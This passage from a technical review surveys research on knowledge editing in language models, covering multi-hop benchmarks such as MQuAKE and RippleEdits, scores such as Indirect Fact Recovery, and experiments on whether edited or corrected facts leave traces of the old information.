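Shi, Huang and colleagues give an example of a three-hop question in *EchoEdit*: "What is the capital of the country where Benny Bailey's music genre originated?" One edit changes Bailey's genre from jazz to doo-wop, and another changes the capital of the United States from Washington to Harrisville. The model has to get from Bailey to doo-wop, then to the United States, then to Harrisville.

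But jazz also comes from the United States, so a model that used the edit about the capital but not the one about Bailey's genre would still answer Harrisville. The final answer therefore tests only one of the two edits. To address this, Shi and colleagues also use a hop-level score, which checks the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

In the early MQuAKE results, edited models did worse as the chains got longer. But some of the difficulty was unrelated to editing. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) notes that even unedited models in the original study answered only 30–40% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

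Zhong and colleagues also proposed a method called MeLLo. It keeps the edits in a memory outside the model, breaks a multi-hop question into simpler ones and adds stored edits to the model's input. For the question about Bailey, the memory would supply his new genre and the new capital, and the model would only need to know where doo-wop comes from. Most of the simpler questions are direct, and edited models answer direct questions much more reliably than downstream ones.

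### Newer scores on both benchmarks

The scores from 2023 are for models that are now very old. Shi and colleagues, who presented their work at a conference in 2026, tested more recent methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

| Questions | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | MeLLo | DecKER | EchoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF (false edits) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 58.2 | 68.6 |
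| MQuAKE-T (real changes) | 45.3 | 43.6 | 58.9 | 81.7 | 89.4 |
| RippleEdits, popular | 8.0 | 8.2 | 26.2 | 46.8 | 53.1 |
| RippleEdits, random | 9.4 | 9.1 | 33.5 | 45.9 | 53.7 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the model's weights, while MeLLo, DecKER and EchoEdit leave them unchanged. DecKER and EchoEdit are newer methods built for this kind of task, and they separate planning the reasoning from looking up facts. They improve greatly on MeLLo, while methods that change the weights still fail on more than nine in ten questions about false edits. The results also depend on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MeLLo scored only 1.9% on MQuAKE-CF, and EchoEdit scored 52.1%.

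Weight-changing methods do far worse here than on direct questions. On the same Llama model, Ren and colleagues measured reliability of 79% for MEMIT and 83% for AlphaEdit after single edits, although they used different facts.

The higher scores on MQuAKE-T may be partly due to Llama 3.1 having learned many of the new facts in its original training, before it was edited. The benchmark uses real changes that happened before its publication in 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024.

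### Whether the old fact can still be deduced

MQuAKE packs a chain of facts into one question. Baser and colleagues instead ask about each link separately, to see whether the facts around an edited one still lead back to the old answer. Suppose an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school in the same fictional world. An evaluator could then ask:

1. Who were Harry Potter's schoolmates? (Ron Weasley)
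2. Which house is Ron Weasley in? (Gryffindor)
3. Which school does Gryffindor belong to? (Hogwarts)

If the model still gives these answers, anyone can deduce that Harry went to Hogwarts, even if the model answers Ilvermorny when asked directly.

Baser and colleagues' evaluation framework, ThinkEval, measures this with a score called Indirect Fact Recovery (IFR). The evaluator estimates the probability that the model gives the original answer to each question in a chain, then multiplies these probabilities. In their example, the probabilities for three questions are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90 before the edit, with a product of about 0.69. After the edit they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, with a product of about 0.48. The chain's IFR is the second product divided by the first, or about 0.7.

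For several chains, IFR is a weighted average:

IFR = Σ [(R′ᵢ / Rᵢ) / √nᵢ] / Σ [1 / √nᵢ]

Rᵢ is the product for chain i before the edit, R′ᵢ is the product after the edit, and nᵢ is the number of questions in the chain. Dividing by √nᵢ gives longer chains less weight, because they connect the subject to the old answer less convincingly.

Only the answer to the first question has to change for the edit to be consistent. If Harry went to Ilvermorny, Ron is no longer his schoolmate, but Ron can still be in Gryffindor and Gryffindor can still belong to Hogwarts. A perfect edit would bring the IFR of this chain down to zero without changing the other two answers. An edit that damaged the model's knowledge of Gryffindor would also lower the IFR, but for the wrong reason. To detect such damage, Baser and colleagues also measure preservation, meaning how well the model retains related facts about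 subjects other than Harry.

One study tested five editing methods on three models with 1,406 chains of up to five questions. To build the chains, the researchers had a model reason step by step about a fact, extracted further facts from its answer, and had people remove errors and add missing facts. The chains suit some models better than others. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 81% of the questions correctly before any edit.

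In the Harry Potter case, Baser and colleagues used AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found 100 paths from Harry to Hogwarts. The edit scored perfectly on the usual test, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, but 80 of the 100 paths still led to Hogwarts. IFR was 0.81 for chains of two questions and 0.40 for chains of five. Despite the perfect score, even the direct question had an IFR of 0.20, which suggests the model still answered Hogwarts about a fifth as often as before.

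Across the whole benchmark, ROME seemed to remove the old fact most thoroughly from the Llama model, with an IFR of 0.13 compared with 0.51 for AlphaEdit. But its preservation score was lower, at 0.69 compared with 0.89. Some of the paths to the old answer probably disappeared because ROME damaged other facts on those paths.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, using the IKE method, did even less to close these paths, and the same model had an IFR of 0.76. This is probably because most questions in a chain don't mention the edited fact, so a sentence about Harry's new school does little to change the model's answers to them.

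IFR comes closer than portability to measuring continued influence because it counts only original answers. However, the evaluator, rather than the model, combines the links. A high IFR shows that the model's answers are inconsistent with the edit and that a user could recover the old fact from them, but not that the model itself would use the old fact when it reasons about Harry.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

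Many studies of editing also use teacher forcing, which makes edits look more successful than they would be in normal use. The evaluator gives the model the correct answer piece by piece and checks at each point whether it predicts the next piece. Ren and colleagues tested an edit that changes the name of Kanye West's child to William Walker Scranton. A model can get credit for predicting "Scranton" after the evaluator has supplied "William Walker", even if it would never have started with "William" on its own.

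In free generation, the model writes the whole answer itself, as it does for an ordinary user. Ren and colleagues used free generation throughout and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one. This model's judgments agreed with people's in 96% of the 250 cases that people checked.

The difference matters most for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Teacher forcing skips the reasoning altogether. Ren and colleagues made 100 separate edits to one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and reset it after each. These are some of the results, in percent:

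| Method | Reliability | Portability |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 |
| MEND | 36.0 | 15.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 |

SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), a simple retrieval method that stores the edits as text, did more than twice as well as ROME on both measures. ROME had a reliability of 80% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, so the reasoning model was harder to edit.

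Portability was half of reliability for both ROME and SCR. ROME's low portability in this test may therefore be due more to failed edits than to the old fact's influence on later reasoning. AlphaEdit succeeded more often than ROME on direct questions, but its portability was only about a fifth of its reliability.

The questions also seem hard for this model. Even with SCR, which conveys the new fact 85% of the time, it answered fewer than half of the downstream questions correctly. Missing background knowledge is one likely reason, since the unedited model answered only 15.5% of the unrelated questions correctly. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, Ren and colleagues didn't limit the test to questions for which the model already knew the other necessary facts.

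### When a model reasons its way out of an edit

Ren and colleagues give four examples of reasoning undermining an edit, but only one clearly ends with the old answer. In that example, the edit changes the constellation of the star Tau Herculis to "Hornax". The model starts with Hornax, reasons that this must be the Latin name for Hercules or the name of the star, and answers Hercules.

In another example, the edit makes Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth whose father was Oedipus. The model begins with "Dagobert?", then writes "Wait, no", describes Eteocles as a king of the Franks, and finally names Clovis I as his father. Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings, so the new fact probably led the model to this answer. Although the model rejected the edit, its answer shows the influence of the new fact more than the old one.

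The other two examples don't end with the old answer either. After an edit that makes Darius III the spouse of Atreus, the model's output first agrees with the edit, then points out that Atreus is a Greek name and concludes that there is no verified spouse. In the Kanye West example, the output drifts from the question to a film role. The examples show that reasoning can undo an edit in several ways, but not how often each happens.

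*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this systematically in models that take both images and text. One example pairs a photograph of the central library of UNAM, the national university of Mexico, with an edit that identifies it as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the edit looks almost perfect. In free generation, the model identifies the library correctly and rejects the edit as contradicting the picture.

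Huang and colleagues count an edit as a grounded success only if the answer is right and the written reasoning relies on the edit. On a reasoning model called Vision-R1, the gap between this score and the score under teacher forcing ranged from 5.5 to 99 percentage points, depending on the method and the images. On LLaVA-1.5, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning, the gap was always below 23 points.

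They also separated images that clearly contradict the edit from images that don't. These are the rates of grounded success when the new fact was in the prompt and the model saw a different photograph of the same subject:

| Model | Image doesn't clearly contradict the edit | Image contradicts the edit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7% | 6.1% |

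Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to models' ability to reason against an edit. They describe Qwen2.5-VL as lacking built-in reasoning of this kind, yet it followed the edits even less often than Vision-R1, which makes their explanation less certain. Newer models may simply rely more on visual input and less on claims in the prompt.

Rejecting these edits also may not be a mistake. The picture shows one building and the edit names another, so a careful person would trust the picture. The models mention the new fact in their reasoning and then reject it, much like readers who remember a retraction but don't believe it. The result is weaker evidence about cases where a correction is true and nothing in the model's input contradicts it.

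Methods that change the weights had a different problem. Vision-R1 never produced its reasoning in the proper format after ordinary finetuning, LoRA or WISE. With WISE, 68% of the outputs were repetitive or garbled. Such failures lower a score for reasons unrelated to the old fact.

### Old answers and other wrong answers

Huang and colleagues' results show how misleading it can be to count only right answers, as portability scores do. Their own method, also called CRANE, retrieves the relevant edit and trains the model to follow it even when the image disagrees. They tested it on multi-hop questions with contradictory images, and also tested a version without the first stage of training, in which the model learns from worked examples:

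| | Full method | Without the first training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 40.8% | 27.3% |
| Used the new fact as a step in the reasoning | 96.9% | 35.9% |
| Fell back on what the image showed | 1.7% | 56.4% |

The full method got 40.8% of the final answers right, but it almost never fell back on the image, so few of its errors came from the original information. The two versions differ by less than 14 points in accuracy and by almost 55 points in how often they fell back on the image.

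Cohen and colleagues made a similar distinction for text models. For each combination of model and method, they sorted 200 wrong answers into three groups:

| Model and method | Original answer | No answer, such as "unknown" | Other wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 XL, prompt | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX, prompt | 10% | 65% | 25% |
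| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA, prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In every case, at most a third of the failures were a return to the old fact. The two stronger models most often gave no answer, which the readers of the fire story who had to name a cause could hardly do.

These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, so original answers make up a smaller share of all answers. On random facts, ROME's average score on LLaMA was 48.7%. If about a fifth of the failures there were original answers, they would make up roughly 10% of all answers. The rate may be higher for questions whose answers should change, because the sample also seems to include questions about facts that should stay the same, where the original answer is correct and so never counted as a failure.

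Shi and colleagues' newer comparisons on RippleEdits and MQuAKE report only how often models answer correctly, as do Ren and colleagues' portability scores. MEMIT scores 7.1% on MQuAKE-CF, but the edited model could be giving the old answer to nearly all the remaining questions or to none of them. A model can also fail a multi-hop question because of the order in which its layers look up the linked facts, regardless of what has happened to the old fact. A low portability score therefore shows that an edit didn't carry over to other questions, but not that the old fact was the reason.

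Even an original-answer rate needs to be compared with the rate for a model that never learned the old fact, and none of these tests includes such a model. IFR compares an edited model with its pre-edit version, which corresponds to readers who saw the claim without a retraction. For some questions, a model that never learned the old fact might still often give the original answer. It could guess from the name that Tau Herculis is in Hercules. In Huang and colleagues' test, one edit renames the film on a poster that reads "Apollo 13", so a model could give the original title just by reading the poster.

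## Measurements of the old fact inside edited networks

An edited model can give the old answer to a downstream question for at least two reasons. The old fact may still be in the network and override the new one, or the new fact may be missing from the part of the network used to answer the question. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have looked for the old fact inside edited networks and then changed parts of those networks to see whether the answers change.

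### The Retain Score

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *KELE* that the question about the president's wife reactivates what is left of the old fact, that the president is Obama, and so leads the model to Michelle Obama. The paper is the published version of their 2024 work on this question.

They measure what is left with the Retain Score. They give the model a direct prompt, such as "The President of the USA is", and look at its logits, the raw scores it computes for every possible next word before turning them into probabilities. The Retain Score is

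RS = (Dₒ − μ) / σ

where Dₒ is the old object's logit, μ is the mean of all the logits and σ is their standard deviation.

As an invented example, suppose the logits have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 both before and after an edit. Before the edit, Obama has a logit of 26 and a Retain Score of (26 − 2) / 2 = 12. After the edit, Obama has a logit of 16 and a Retain Score of 7, while Biden has a logit of 28. Biden's logit is 12 higher than Obama's, which makes Biden about 160,000 times as likely. The model will practically never answer Obama to the direct question, even though Obama still scores far above the average word.

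In GPT-J, Retain Scores clustered around 10 to 15 before editing, and many were still between 5 and 10 after ROME edits. Some of the remaining score would probably appear even in a model that had never learned the facts, because a politician's name fits a sentence about the president better than most words do and would get a high logit anyway. The Retain Score doesn't subtract this baseline.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the Retain Score predicts answers to MQuAKE's multi-hop questions. For each question, they added up the scores of its edited facts. As the total rose, the edited GPT-J gave the original answer more often and the correct one less often.

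This is what we'd expect if the old facts caused the errors, but other explanations are possible. The total tends to grow with the number of edits, and questions that depend on several edits may be harder. Well-known facts also start with high scores, and a model that knows a subject well may have other ways to reach the old answer.

One of the paper's examples seems to show such a shortcut. The edit changes the child of the filmmaker Satyajit Ray from Sandip Ray to Kisshomaru Ueshiba, who is Japanese. The question is about the citizenship of the child of the creator of Feluda, a fictional Indian detective. The model edited with ROME outputs "India" and a statement that the Feluda saga "is a tale of India". It may have got India from Feluda without using any fact about Ray's child.

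### Erasing what is left

A stronger test is to weaken the old fact and see whether the old answers become rarer. The KELE method does this by changing ROME's search for the value vector v∗. It adds a penalty so that v∗ also lowers the old object's logit:

Lₑ = max(0, Dₒ − D[k])

D[k] is the k-th highest logit. If k is 3, Obama's logit is 16 and the third-highest logit is 14, the penalty is 2, and the optimization pushes Obama's logit down. Once Obama's logit is no higher than the third-highest, the penalty is zero and the optimization stops lowering it. This limit is meant to protect other facts that involve Obama.

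KELE then writes v∗ into the network with the same formula as ROME, so comparing the two methods comes close to a controlled test of the erasure. Zhang and colleagues asked the MQuAKE questions in three ways: alone, with worked examples, and with examples that reason step by step. These are the averages, in percent:

| Model and method | Correct answer | Original answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
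| GPT-J, unedited | 5.5 | 35.2 | 59.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 14.6 | 18.4 | 67.0 |
| GPT-J, KELE | 16.4 | 13.3 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA-2, unedited | 7.7 | 48.4 | 43.8 |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 14.0 | 37.3 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-2, KELE | 19.0 | 27.4 | 53.6 |

Erasure made old answers rarer in both models, which is good evidence that the old fact causes some of those answers. Stronger erasure (a higher k) reduced them further. General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because KELE preserved similar facts about other subjects as well as ROME did (76.4% versus 76.0% on GPT-J).

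However, the gain in correct answers was small. On GPT-J, original answers fell by 5.1 percentage points compared with ROME, but correct answers rose by only 1.8. On LLaMA-2, the changes were 9.8 and 5.0 points. Removing the old fact therefore often led to a different wrong answer. Most of GPT-J's errors weren't original answers to begin with, and the unedited model could give the original answer to only about a third of the questions.

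The averages also include questions in which the edit changes the last fact of the chain. In these, the old object is the original answer, so lowering its logit could make the model give that answer less often even if it never reasoned from the old fact. A cleaner test would use only edits to earlier facts, as in the president example, where KELE lowers the logit of "Obama" but the original answer is "Michelle".

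### Old answers in newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021 and LLaMA-2 from 2023. More recent studies have used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which are also small and no longer current. These studies have a narrower scope than KELE, testing whether the old answer to a direct prompt can still be recovered.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, edited models with ROME and MEMIT and set some weights in an edited matrix to zero. For each combination of model and editing method, they trained a single pattern of zeros, called a mask, to make the model prefer the old answers. They then tested the mask on edits to other facts.

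Without the mask, the edited Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models preferred the old answer less than 2% of the time. With the mask, which set 8% to 15% of the matrix to zero, they preferred it for 68% to 79% of the new test edits. The mask wasn't trained on those facts and can't contain their answers, so the old answers must have come from the rest of the network.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress old facts rather than overwrite them. They argue that the edit adds an unusually strong signal at the edited layer, and that later attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, pick up this signal at the expense of the old fact. When they applied the mask while ROME was making its edits, its success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME seems to depend on the masked weights.

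They also argue that suppression explains why edits fail to carry over to related facts. This claim goes beyond their experiments, which tested direct prompts and general language ability. An old fact could remain in the weights without affecting the model's answers to downstream questions.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers from edited models without changing any weights. They trained 16 vectors to bring back a model's pre-edit predictions and placed them in front of each prompt. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, the vectors recovered the old answer for 80% of the edited facts held out of training. A version made of ordinary text did so for 49%.

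The trained vectors also helped models that had never been edited, raising the share of facts they recalled correctly from 36% to 55% on average. The vectors therefore seem to improve recall in general, and may bring out old facts that would have little influence in normal use. Baser and colleagues say they haven't established a causal mechanism or shown that the old fact is still intact inside the network.

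### Reminders of the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that ordinary text can also bring back old answers. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but answers Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

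The added text was either a question like this one, a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, or the old answer repeated several times. This is how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer, in percent:

| Added text | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary | 55.0 | 52.8 | 72.5 |
| Old answer repeated | 61.7 | 40.2 | 68.2 |
| Question | 38.4 | 37.2 | 34.5 |

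All three methods scored 100% on the usual test of whether an edit had worked. The table doesn't measure how common superficial edits are, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND.

The added text also cues the old answer, much as a closed question about the fire can remind readers of the gas cylinders. Even a model that had never been trained on who was president might output "Biden" after the name appears several times in its input, so some of the effect may not come from the old fact.

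To find which parts of the network were responsible, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the added text and copied internal states from one run to the other. At the end of the subject's name, the states that mattered were in early layers, where the added text weakened the new answer but hardly strengthened the old one. At the end of the prompt, copying states from later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one.

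Some attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) in these later layers seemed to bring in the old answer. In the Llama model edited with ROME, switching off the heads whose own output pointed most clearly to the old answer lowered its average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models and two editing methods, the old answer lost 16 to 25 percentage points and the new one gained 3 to 14.

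They also removed only the parts of each head's output that contributed most to the old answer. Removing the top tenth lowered the old answer's probability by 8 to 13 points.

These interventions show that the heads help produce the old answer after a reminder, but not that they store the old fact. Attention heads can copy a name from earlier in the text, and the reminder usually contains the old answer. With the heads switched off, the old answer was still more likely than the new one. A better test would use text that is related to the old fact but doesn't reveal the old answer.

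### How far an edit spreads

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, studied how far the new fact reaches. They compared the gradients of two facts. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how much that probability would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

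GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

x is the edited fact and y is a related one, and each has a question q and an answer a. A value near 1 means the two answers depend on the weights in nearly the same way. A value near 0 means that changing the weights to affect one answer should have little effect on the other.

An edit to x should affect y more when their gradients point the same way, because a small step of size η along the gradient for x changes the probability of y's answer by about η∇Pₓ · ∇Pᵧ. ROME and MEMIT don't follow this gradient directly, so it wasn't obvious that the same would hold for them.

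Qin and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 using RippleEdits, mainly its edits about popular subjects. The correlation between GradSim and how well an edit carried over to related questions was as high as 0.85. They found no significant correlation for questions whose answers should stay the same.

The correlation may be weaker evidence than it looks. The results form two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and failed edits. A large gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one.

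An edit can spread in ways that make no logical sense. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". A sentence and its negation have very similar gradients, so an edit to one also affects the other. Some models also answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks.

In a bilingual model, edits made in one language carried over poorly to the other, and GradSim between the two languages was close to zero. In such cases, the new fact may not affect the model's answer. GradSim doesn't measure how much of the old fact is left, and Qin and colleagues note that they found a correlation, not a cause.

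### Edits in the wrong layer

A more specific reason why a new fact may be out of reach is the order of a network's layers. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", the model has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then look up its country. Biran and colleagues had earlier found that models tend to do the first lookup in early layers and the second in later ones.

Suppose ROME edits layer 5 to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain. If a question describes the building without naming it, the model might not identify it until layer 10, after the edited layer has already run. The later layers may still hold the old fact, so the model could answer the United Arab Emirates. The edit can work for a direct question because the question names the Burj Khalifa from the start.

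He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* by using ROME to edit different layers of GPT-J. They used 240 two-step MQuAKE questions in which the edit changed the first fact and 359 in which it changed the second. The prompts encouraged the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of two-step questions it answered correctly, except for the last column, which shows how often the model still preferred the true answer for similar subjects in a separate CounterFact test.

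| Edited layers | Edit to the first fact | Edit to the second fact | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

Single-layer edits worked better in early layers for the first fact and in later layers for the second, as the layer-order account predicts. The results for the first fact are weaker evidence, because late edits also did badly on rephrased direct questions. Accuracy on those questions was 92.5% after edits to layer 5 but 31.7% after edits to layer 20.

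For the second fact, direct accuracy also fell, from 79.7% to 28.1%, but accuracy on two-step questions rose from 3.9% to 10.0%. This is hard to explain unless the layer affects when the model can use the fact.

The last row shows redundant editing, in which He and colleagues wrote the same fact into six layers to make a copy available wherever the model looks it up. They ran ROME on each layer separately, then put all the edited matrices into one model. Average accuracy on the two-step questions rose from 16.1% with layer 5 alone to 31.6%.

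But all the gain came from edits to the second fact, and accuracy on edits to the first fact was lower than with layer 5 alone. When an edit changes the second fact, the new object is the correct final answer, so a model that outputs "Spain" far too often would get many of these questions right without carrying out both steps.

Redundant editing seems to make models overuse the new object. With six layers edited, the model still preferred the true answer for only 17% of similar subjects, and its fluency score fell by more than half. So we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement comes from having the fact in the right layer.

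An edit can also make a new fact so strong that the model gives it as the final answer instead of reasoning from it. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, a model asked which country has the tallest building should answer France, but it may answer "Eiffel Tower". Among cases in which the correct answer would rank first if the intermediate answer were removed, this error made up about 30% after edits to layer 5 and 56% after edits to six layers, compared with 3% in the unedited model. These errors are not explained by the old fact or by the absence of the new one.

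*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports a more direct test of the link between the two steps. Finetuned models answered only about 30% of 213 two-step questions correctly. In unedited models, the researchers inserted the internal representation of the intermediate answer at one layer at a time. The models could complete the second step only if the researchers inserted it no later than the middle layers.

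They conclude that finetuning stores a new fact in a form that the model can give as an answer but can't use in the next step. The intervention shows that the second step can fail simply because the intermediate answer arrives too late, even without a competing old fact.

### When both explanations apply

Among these studies, only KELE weakened the old fact and then counted how often the model gave old answers to downstream questions, so its erasure results are the best evidence that the old fact causes some of the errors. The masks and trained vectors show that much of the old information survives an edit, but not that it affects later reasoning. The results on layer order and gradients mostly concern where the new fact can be used.

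Both explanations may apply to the same question. If an edit in layer 5 comes too early for a lookup in layer 15, the model can't retrieve the new fact there and may answer with the old fact stored in layer 15. KELE wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it edits only one layer (layer 7 in GPT-J and layer 5 in LLaMA-2). This could be why both models still gave many old answers.

An experiment could test this by erasing the old fact from the later layers as well, without writing the new one there. Correct answers should become more common if the old fact had been blocking a new fact that the model could otherwise use. If the model could not use the new fact even without the old one, other errors should mostly replace the old answers. KELE's results on GPT-J look more like this second outcome, since correct answers rose by only about a third as much as old answers fell.

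## Models trained on a falsehood and on its correction

In a few experiments, researchers train a model on a falsehood, counter it with further training or with warnings, and then look for traces of it. Unlike most editing studies, these experiments can include comparison models that were not trained on the falsehood.

### A guessing game about capital cities

Tian and Rizoiu wanted a task in which a changed decision could only come from changed factual answers, so they built a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight city cards, which are a country's true capital, the false capital from the training data and six other cities. A simple program has to pick the capital using only the trained model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The model never sees the whole board, and its training includes nothing about the game.

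Each card has a code of seven ones and zeros, with one digit for each question. Each question names the four cards that have a 1 in its position, so the seven answers also form a code, and the program picks the card whose code is closest to it. Any two cards' codes differ in four positions, so a single wrong answer doesn't change which card the program picks. The program can rank the false capital above the true one only if at least three of the four questions that separate them get the answer that fits the false capital, or two if a tie-break favors it.

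A model may lean toward the word "true" or "false" whatever the question is. To cancel this out, the researchers ask about each group of four cards and also about the other four:

p = σ(½[ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′)])

S is the group in the question and S′ is the other four cards. ℓ(S) is the log probability of "true" minus that of "false" when the question is about S, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If ℓ is 3 for the group that includes Paris and 1 for the other group, p is σ(1), or about 0.73. A p of 0.5 or more counts as a yes.

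The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each target country. As described earlier, matched models read true statements in the same places. These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Preferred the false capital on direct questions after false training | Picked the false capital in the game (true training / false training) | Picked the true capital in the game (true training / false training) |
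|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 56.5 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 / 5.6 | 88.7 / 85.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 / 13.4 | 88.1 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 96.1 |

Training on the falsehood reversed nearly all the direct answers but had a much smaller effect on the game. Across the eight models, it raised the share of boards on which the program picked the false capital by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

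False training could also affect the game when the model answered the direct question correctly. With only 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-1.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (a case is one country in one training run). But those 15 cases accounted for 12 of the 18 boards on which false training changed the pick from the true capital to the false one. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way on only 1.5 boards on average. This resembles continued influence, but the false statements had not yet been corrected.

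The false capitals influenced more answers when the models had to name the capital first. Tian and Rizoiu put 231 questions about the currency or continent of a country's capital to three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had learned false capitals. When the prompt told the model to name the capital before answering, 63 answers fit the false city. When the prompt asked for just the answer, one did.

### Correction restored the answers but broke the game

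Tian and Rizoiu ran their main correction study only on Qwen2.5-1.5B, in three runs, each with a different set of 11 countries. This time the false statements replaced all the true ones about those countries, giving each country the capital of another in its set. The researchers then trained the models on the true statements for 2,048 updates. They gave the same correction to comparison models previously trained only on true statements.

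After correction, the models that had learned false capitals preferred the true one in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game, the program with these models picked the true capital on 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. With the comparison models, which had received the same correction, it picked the true capital on 88.4% of boards.

The old claim explains very few of the errors, so they are not good evidence of its continued influence. The program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, whereas random picking would have produced about 103. On 696 boards, the program picked a wrong card even though the model preferred the true capital in all five versions of the direct question.

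The answers to individual questions also suggest a general loss of ability. The corrected models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was right and to 49.0% of the others. Three of the seven questions on each board put the true and false capitals in the same group, so the right answer is the same whichever capital the model has learned. The corrected models got 39.1% of these questions right, compared with 86.1% for the comparison models. The corrected models got about half of all questions right, so they must have got nearly 60% right on the other four questions per board, where the two capitals lead to different answers. Those answers therefore slightly favored the true capital.

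The false training alone hadn't caused this collapse, since accuracy in the game was still 81.1% to 93.5% before correction. Equally long training on text that left out the target countries didn't have the same effect. Relative to that training, correction lowered accuracy by 27 to 72 points more in the falsely trained models than in the comparison models. Correcting a model with this history seems to have damaged its ability to answer such questions. To find the cause, the researchers propose separately varying whether true statements stay in the data, how they assign the false capitals, and how often the model reads them.

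Training a model on a falsehood can also damage its other abilities. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that ordinary synthetic document finetuning on a false fact weakened a model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones.

The damage was far smaller in a second study, in which the false statements appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Correction brought both groups of models to 98.8% on direct comparisons. The falsely trained models' accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the effect of correction relative to the comparison models was positive in some runs and negative in others.

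A trace of the falsehood survived in these models. The true capital's median lead in log-probability was much smaller in the corrected models (4.5 to 5.1) than in the comparison models (12.9 to 16.8). When a prompt told the models to use the false capital, the program picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the comparison models. But in normal play, the false capital accounted for only 31 of 143 wrong picks, which is slightly more than the one in seven expected from random errors and less than 4% of all boards.

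Leaving the falsehood out of later training did not remove it, and correcting the model's answers required training on the true statements. After 2,048 updates on text that didn't mention the target countries, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

The collapse in the game appeared in one small model. The researchers also screened two other models and two other kinds of fact, but in six of the nine combinations the comparison models couldn't play the game well enough to continue. With Llama-3.1-8B, correction also pushed the comparison models below the required 80% in the game, so the losses there can't be attributed to false training.

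### The number faded and the arson story stayed

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. The police had actually taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

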